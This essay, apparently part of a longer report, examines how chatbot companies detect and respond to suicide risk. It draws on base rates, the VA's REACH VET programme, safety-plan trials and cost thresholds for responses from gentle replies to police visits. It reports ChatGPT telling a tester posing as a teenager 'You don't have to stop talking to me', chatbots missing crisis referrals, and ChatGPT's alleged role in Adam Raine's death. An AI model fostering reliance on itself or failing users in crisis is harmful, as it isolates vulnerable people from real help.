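Suppose that, in one year, 100 users die by suicide after sending as many high-scoring messages as Adam did. The lawsuits over their deaths would look the same whether 1,000 users or a million had sent that many. But the death rate would be one in ten if 1,000 users had, which would give a company strong grounds for contacting all of them, and one in 10,000 if a million had.

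Public cases also make detection look easier than it is. Suppose 1,000 users of a chatbot die by suicide in a year, and 300 of them had told it about suicidal thoughts. Families find and publish the chats in 20 of those 300 cases. Every public case contains a clear warning, which suggests that a detector could reach 100% sensitivity, but one that caught every such warning would have flagged only 30% of the users who died.

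Whether anyone discovers a chatbot's role in a death depends partly on luck. Sophie's parents had searched her journals and voice memos before her friend thought of checking her chat history, and the Raines say that ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched Adam's devices.

Larger collections have the same problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues at The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Journalists are much more likely to hear about the worst crises, so these figures don't show that 6% of such crises are fatal. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs, but more complaints would not solve the problem, because they would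 still leave out the users who came to no harm.

A count of deaths also can't show that chatbots raise the suicide rate. Among 1.2 billion users, a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year (an illustrative figure) would mean 120,000 deaths a year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of those people would have talked to a chatbot in the week they died. Chatbots might also have prevented other deaths, and those cases don't lead to lawsuits.

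These cases are still useful, because a single case can show that a failure is possible. OpenAI's description of what happened in June 2025 shows that, under its old criteria, it did not report a user account that it would report now. A company can fix a fault like that without knowing how common it is.

### How hindsight makes signs look clearer

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. The Raines' complaint says that a proper analysis of Adam's chats would have revealed "textbook warning signs". It probably would have, but readers of the complaint know how the story ends and find the most alarming messages within a few pages. By April, if each of his 300 daily chats was one message, the software was flagging only about 1% of them. (That is still some 20 times the share of all ChatGPT messages that OpenAI thinks contain signs of suicidal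 thoughts or intent, although the two figures come from different methods.)

After the Tumbler Ridge attack, reporters found that the attacker had built a video game simulating a mass shooting and posted pictures of herself at a gun range. The game is disturbing even without hindsight, but the pictures look sinister mainly because of the attack, since many people post similar ones and never hurt anyone.

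The staff debate in June 2025 is better evidence because it took place before the attack, so hindsight did not influence the employees who wanted to call the police. But judging their instincts would require knowing how many other accounts they wanted to report. Their concern was a strong signal if they raised the alarm about only three accounts that year, but the leaders' reluctance is easier to understand if the number was 3,000.

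O'Leary said OpenAI would now refer the account, but she said so 16 days after the attack, when everyone involved knew the outcome. A fairer test would give reviewers a mix of old accounts, some from people who later harmed someone and many from people who did not, and ask which they would refer without telling them the outcomes. The set would have to leave out cases as famous as this one.

### What companies could publish

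Companies already hold much of the data needed to estimate error rates. The most useful would be:

- **Counts at each step.** For each month, the number of accounts that software flagged, staff read, investigators assessed, and the company banned or reported, with the threshold in force at the time.
- **Outcomes for a sample at each step.** The sample should include accounts that staff dismissed, since otherwise nobody can tell how many dangerous ones they let go.
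- **Times.** How long each case took from the first flag to a human decision, and from that decision to any action.
- **A search that starts from all deaths.** A coroner could list every suicide in a region in one year and, where the law and the families allow, ask companies which of those people had accounts and what the software had registered. This would include people who never wrote anything alarming.

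The last of these would measure sensitivity without asking living users to share their conversations. It could not measure positive predictive value, because it leaves out everyone who survived. To measure that, a company would have to follow up with the people it flagged.

As a first step, the coroner at the Tumbler Ridge inquest could ask OpenAI how many accounts its staff considered reporting in June 2025, how many they reported, and what is known about those they did not report.

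## Whether acting on a warning helps

Even a perfect forecast prevents harm only if someone acts on it and has effective help to offer. When that help is available, a mediocre forecast can also save lives. The best evidence on what help achieves comes from hospitals. Chatbot companies have several ways to respond to a warning, but most published tests measure whether a response appears, not what happens to the user afterwards.

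### Why successful help makes a forecast look wrong

Suppose a model flags Ana, a clinician phones her that evening, and she gets through the night safely. The flag will appear in the clinic's data as a false alarm, but nobody can tell whether the call prevented an attempt or she would never have made one.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 people. Without help, 100 of the flagged people and 100 of the other 9,000 would attempt suicide.

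| | No help | Help prevents 40% of flagged people's attempts | Help backfires and adds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts among flagged people | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| Attempts among the others | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 10% | 6% | 12% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 38% | 55% |

A forecast that people act on looks less accurate when the help works and more accurate when it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this result for a simple case in which doctors used to treat nobody and now treat only patients with high scores. If the model's AUC then rises, the treatment harmed those patients, and if it falls, the treatment helped. The paper also shows that if a model's probabilities are right both before and after doctors start using it, using it has not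 changed patients' outcomes. For example, if the model predicted a 10% risk of attempting suicide for a group and 10% still attempt it, acting on the forecast did not help that group.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh point out that the better the help works, the faster a model will seem to deteriorate. (Walsh developed the Vanderbilt model described earlier.) A hospital might then abandon a useful model. It might also retrain the model on the new data, in which people like Ana rarely attempt suicide. The model could then stop flagging them, and the calls would stop too.

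The accuracy of warnings can also fall because patients and record-keeping change, so a drop doesn't prove that help is working. To find out, a hospital has to compare flagged people who got help with similar people who did not.

### How REACH VET works

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has acted on risk scores across its health service since 2017, through the REACH VET programme. Once a month, software scores every patient who has used the service in the past two years. It uses 61 items from their records, including recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, diagnoses and medicines, and lists the top 0.1% at each facility. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, describe what happens next:

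1. A coordinator tells a clinician that the patient is on the list.
2. The clinician reviews the patient's care and considers changes, such as a safety plan, closer attention to stressful events or help with coping.
3. The clinician contacts the patient, and they decide together what to change.

The call has no script, but Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, said in Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that the clinician might begin by telling the veteran "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide". The clinician then offers help and asks what the veteran thinks of it.

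Staff reached about 32% of newly flagged patients in March 2017 and 61% in December 2018. Later figures from McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, imply about 88% by September 2021.

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. An average of 6,276 patients had scores in the top 0.1% each month, and 325 of them (5.2%) attempted or died by suicide within 30 days. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, follow-up calls were cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged people would attempt suicide within a year. By that standard, the VA could set its cut-off much lower.

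A lack of staff time is the likely obstacle to acting on warnings. A suicide prevention team at one facility told the US Government Accountability Office that it typically handled 150 to 200 high-risk veterans, and staff at another facility described burnout and turnover.

### What the evaluations found

A model tends to flag people when they are at their worst, so many improve afterwards whether or not anyone helps. McCarthy and colleagues allowed for this by comparing four groups totalling 173,313 people. The groups were patients with scores in the top 0.1% and patients just below the cut-off, both during the programme and in an earlier period when nobody acted on the scores. The table shows the change in the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt, from the six months before they entered the group to the six months after.

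| Period | Top 0.1% | Just below the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

Attempts fell in every group, but the top group's extra improvement was two percentage points larger once clinicians were acting on the scores. Adjusting for age and sex raised that estimate to five points, a surprisingly large change for such a simple adjustment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The groups' trends also differed slightly before anyone entered them. But clinicians who watch patients more closely may record more of their attempts, which would hide some of the benefit.

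The programme was also associated with slightly more completed appointments, fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and an eight-point rise in the share of patients who received a new safety plan.

There is no sign yet that the REACH VET programme reduces deaths. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed patients for up to two years and estimated that the suicide rate was 8% lower with the programme, with a margin of error from 32% lower to 24% higher. Over one year the estimate was 25% higher, again with a margin of error that included no effect. They calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients, and they had 247,481 observations. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the programme doesn't save lives.

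The programme may help some groups less than others. People who die by suicide tend to be older and in worse physical health than those who survive an attempt, and are more often male.

The narrow cut-off also limits how many deaths acting on a warning can prevent. In the months that Harris and colleagues studied, an average of 179 patients died by suicide within 30 days, and only 3.4 of them were in the top 0.1%. Preventing all the deaths in that group would have lowered the total by about 2%. Kessler, who helped build the model, told Government Executive that applying another model to recently hospitalised veterans would reach three times as many of those who die, for the same money and effort.

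The score adds to ordinary care, since GAO found that it identified veterans whom other methods had missed. A new version has been in use since June 2025, but both evaluations cover only the first. According to *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, the developers of the new version used data on more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors that change over time. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version counts military sexual trauma and partner violence as risk factors and no longer uses race or ethnicity.

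Like other scores built from records, the monthly list cannot predict which night will be bad for a veteran, but a call can give the veteran a plan for such a night.

### Safety plans and follow-up calls

Hospitals have better evidence for offering help after a crisis than for offering it in response to a risk score. A study led by Barbara Stanley, described by Psychiatric News (2018), included 1,640 adults who came to nine veterans' emergency departments in a suicidal crisis but did not need a hospital stay. Five departments gave patients a safety plan and follow-up phone calls, and four continued their usual care. Patients who got the plan and calls had about half the odds of suicidal behaviour over the next six months compared with those who got usual care, according to The Journalist's Resource. The treatment depended on which hospital a patient went to, so other differences between the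 hospitals may explain some of this large effect.

A trial with nearly 1,400 suicidal patients in eight emergency departments tested extra screening, guidance on safety planning and regular phone calls (Brown University, 2017). This help lowered the risk of a suicide attempt by 20% and the total number of attempts by 30%. The second figure is larger because it also counts repeat attempts by the same person.

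Staff in both studies offered help because patients were suicidal when they arrived. This is detection rather than forecasting, so it needed no statistical risk score. The results support the view of clinicians who want to help everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm. Like the trials behind the simulation by Ross and colleagues, they don't show whether the same calls work for people whom software picks out. REACH VET is the best available evidence on that.

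Follow-up calls may matter as much as the safety plan. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a review, reports that safety planning seemed to work better alongside phone calls, "caring contacts" (brief messages of support) or coordinated care than on its own. For children and adolescents, Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits to hospital. They could pool only five studies, with 36 to 250 participants each, and rated none at low risk of bias. That is too little evidence to conclude that safety plans fail for young people, but a company should not assume that a plan written by a chatbot would protect a teenager.

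### Crisis-line messages and gentler replies

A chatbot's mildest response to a warning is to suggest a crisis line. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the US and to Samaritans in the UK. The company can show the message immediately, and a false alarm wastes a few seconds of the user's time. But help is delayed until the user decides to call.

Research that TIME reported in October 2026 found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help (Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT the same year and found that its new mode for teenagers missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought it should have made. General models did better in MIRROR-Eval, but it covered only suicidal users, while the Institute's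 tests also included psychosis, mania and eating disorders, where the need for a referral may be less obvious.

None of these tests shows how many people call a crisis line after a message, or whether those who call are safer.

The chatbot can also change its own replies without alerting anyone else. It can ask directly about suicide, withhold dangerous details and encourage the person to contact someone. After a false alarm, a novelist or a nurse may get a vaguer answer. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer unsatisfactory replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. This figure doesn't show whether the replies helped users.

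A warm reply can be unsafe. Tom Siegel, who leads the Institute, told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that ChatGPT's answers in a crisis had become shorter and better. But when a tester posing as a teenager wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." That reply might comfort a lonely teenager but make them less likely to talk to anyone else.

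### Alerts to parents

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive a notification when ChatGPT detects a serious risk. The Institute's testers received alerts only from linked accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, and none from new ones. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) puts the total at two. That is a very low number for a test about teenagers' safety, although it doesn't measure sensitivity, since some prompts may not have called for an alert.

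OpenAI said the alerts were missing because a new link takes hours to activate, but Siegel told NPR that several accounts were past that period and still produced no alerts. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how soon alerts should start and what triggers them.

The Institute infers that alerts depend on a build-up of worrying messages rather than on how serious any one message is. If so, OpenAI may have chosen this design to avoid frightening parents over a single dark joke. This design would catch a teenager who gets steadily worse over several weeks, as Adam allegedly did, but would be slowest to flag a sudden first crisis. A better rule would send an alert after either a build-up or one explicit statement of intent.

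Nobody has shown that these alerts prevent suicide attempts. They plausibly could, because a parent, unlike a chatbot, can stay with a child, make the home safer and arrange care. A false alarm does much more harm than an unneeded crisis-line message, since the teenager loses some privacy and may face an angry or frightened parent.

### Human review

A person who reads the whole conversation can rule out many false alarms before anyone contacts a family or the police, but reading takes time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review.

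A small shortage of staff can quickly become a long delay. Suppose a team can read 1,000 conversations a day. If software flags 900 a day, the team can read them all the same day. If the company lowers its threshold and the software flags 1,100, the backlog grows by 100 a day. After a month, 3,000 conversations are waiting, and a new one waits about three days unless staff move it up the queue. Severe suicidal thoughts often last only a few hours, so with the lower threshold the software would flag more people in danger, but staff would reach fewer of them in time.

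REACH VET avoids this because its list has a fixed size. A chatbot company could likewise set the threshold for review by how many conversations its staff can read within an hour, and use automatic responses below it. It would then have to hire more reviewers or accept that a person just below the threshold gets no human attention.

Reviewing people's conversations intrudes on their privacy even when it leads to nothing. One reviewer, Sarah, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living, according to the Pulitzer Center. Most of the people whose conversations she read presumably never knew that she had read them.

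### Calls to the police

Only police or an ambulance crew can reach someone who has stopped replying. Meta asks emergency services to check on people at risk of suicide, but it does not publish what happened to those people. OpenAI's criteria for contacting the police cover only harm to others. Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, it decided not to report a risk of that kind.

A call also takes time, because the company first has to decide whether the danger is real, work out who and where the user is, and find the right emergency service. If the address is out of date, officers may frighten a stranger while the person in danger gets no help.

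### The harms of acting, and why some are worth accepting

An unwanted visit from armed officers can frighten someone who is already in crisis, and as Van Dort warns, it can escalate. The harm is greatest when the flag was wrong, but the visit can be dangerous even when the flag was correct.

An alert can also reach the wrong person. The new REACH VET model includes partner violence as a risk factor for suicide, and some people at high risk live with the partner who is hurting them. The parent linked to a teenager's account may be the abuser, or may react badly to something else in the chats, such as the child's sexuality. Adults can avoid this by choosing their own trusted contact. OpenAI has considered letting teenagers choose one too, with parental oversight, but that oversight could defeat the purpose if the parent is the person the teenager needs to avoid. Alerts should therefore contain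 as little of the conversation as possible.

People may also stop telling the chatbot how they feel. Suppose 300 people who would otherwise attempt suicide tell a chatbot about their thoughts, and gentler replies alone prevent 5% of the attempts, or 15. If the company adds alerts that raise the share to 15%, and everyone keeps confiding in the chatbot, 45 attempts are prevented. The alerts do more good than harm as long as fewer than 200 of the 300 people stop confiding. But if the alerts raise the share only to 6%, the gain disappears once 50 people stop. A company has to know how well its alerts work to know how many people can stop confiding before the alerts do more harm than good.

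The case for accepting these harms is that most are temporary, while death is permanent. A parent can apologise for overreacting. David Shulkin, who ran the VA when REACH VET began, recalled veterans asking clinicians how they had known to call at the worst time of their lives. Such stories show that some people welcome a call they did not ask for. They don't show that the score can identify the right day to call, because some of the tens of thousands of calls will reach people on a terrible day by chance.

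This argument is convincing for phone calls and for alerts to someone the user has chosen. It is convincing for police visits only when there is strong evidence of danger, because the possible harms include injury and death.

### A different threshold for each response

The reasoning behind net benefit gives a rule for choosing thresholds. If H is the harm of acting on a false alarm and B is the benefit of acting on a correct warning, acting is worthwhile when the chance of harm to the person is above H/(H + B). The values of H/B below are invented, but their order is realistic.

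| Response | H/B | Act above | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler reply and a direct question | 1/1,000 | 0.1% | None |
| Crisis-line message | 1/500 | 0.2% | Until the user calls |
| Human review | 1/100 | 1% | Minutes to days |
| Alert to a chosen contact | 1/20 | 5% | Review, then until the contact responds |
| Police visit | 1 | 50% | Review, then finding the person |

B depends on how well the response works and whether it arrives in time. If an alert helps half as often as the company assumed, H/B doubles to 1/10 and the threshold rises to 9%. The same happens if half the alerts arrive after the crisis is over.

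The estimated chance of a suicide attempt should cover the period that the response can affect, which for a police visit is the next few hours. Attempts are so rare on any one night that a score alone will almost never justify a visit, but an explicit statement that an attempt is under way would.

A mild response can also provide the evidence for a stronger one. Suppose Ana's messages on Wednesday about lost sleep and nothing mattering after tonight put her chance of a suicide attempt at 0.5%. That justifies a gentler reply and a crisis-line message. The chatbot also asks whether she is thinking of killing herself, and she answers yes. If that answer is 20 times as common among people who will make an attempt as among those who won't, her chance rises to about 9%, which justifies having a reviewer read the chat and alert the contact she chose. The question and answer take a minute or two.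 If she answers no instead, the chatbot should still keep its careful tone, because people in danger sometimes say no.

### The trial that would settle it

The VA could start with a fairly simple trial. Patients just below REACH VET's cut-off currently get no call from the programme, so the VA could phone a random half of them. Nobody would lose care, and the VA could use the other half to measure how accurate the score is when nobody acts on it. The trial would test whether a call prompted by a score prevents suicide attempts, but not whether a chatbot's graded responses save lives.

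To test whether acting on a warning helps, a chatbot company would need to assign whole regions at random. Some would keep the present safeguards. The others would get graded responses like those in the table, with enough reviewers to read urgent conversations within an hour. Randomising regions rather than individuals matters because how openly people talk depends on what they hear about the policy, and everyone in a region would hear the same thing.

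Researchers would have to count suicides and hospital-treated self-harm among all users, including those the software never flagged. Otherwise a policy that scared people into silence could look successful, because the software would flag fewer of the people who went on to attempt suicide.

The trial would have to be enormous. A rule of thumb of the kind McCarthy and colleagues used puts the number of people needed in each group at about 16 × p(1 − p)/d², where p is the average rate of the outcome and d is the difference to detect. If 0.2% of users go to hospital after self-harm each year, and the graded responses lower that rate by 4%, to 0.192%, each group would need about 5 million people. For deaths, at 10 per 100,000 a year, detecting the same 4% reduction would take about 98 million people per group. Randomising regions rather than individuals would raise both numbers, since people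 in the same region tend to have similar risks.

OpenAI is one of the few organisations with enough users to run such a trial. Independent researchers should hold the outcome data and be able to stop the trial early. They should also track how many users mention suicidal thoughts in each region. If hospital-treated self-harm fell and people kept talking about suicide as openly as before, other companies would have good reason to adopt the same responses. If disclosures fell sharply but self-harm did not, OpenAI should drop the alerts and police calls first and keep the gentler replies.
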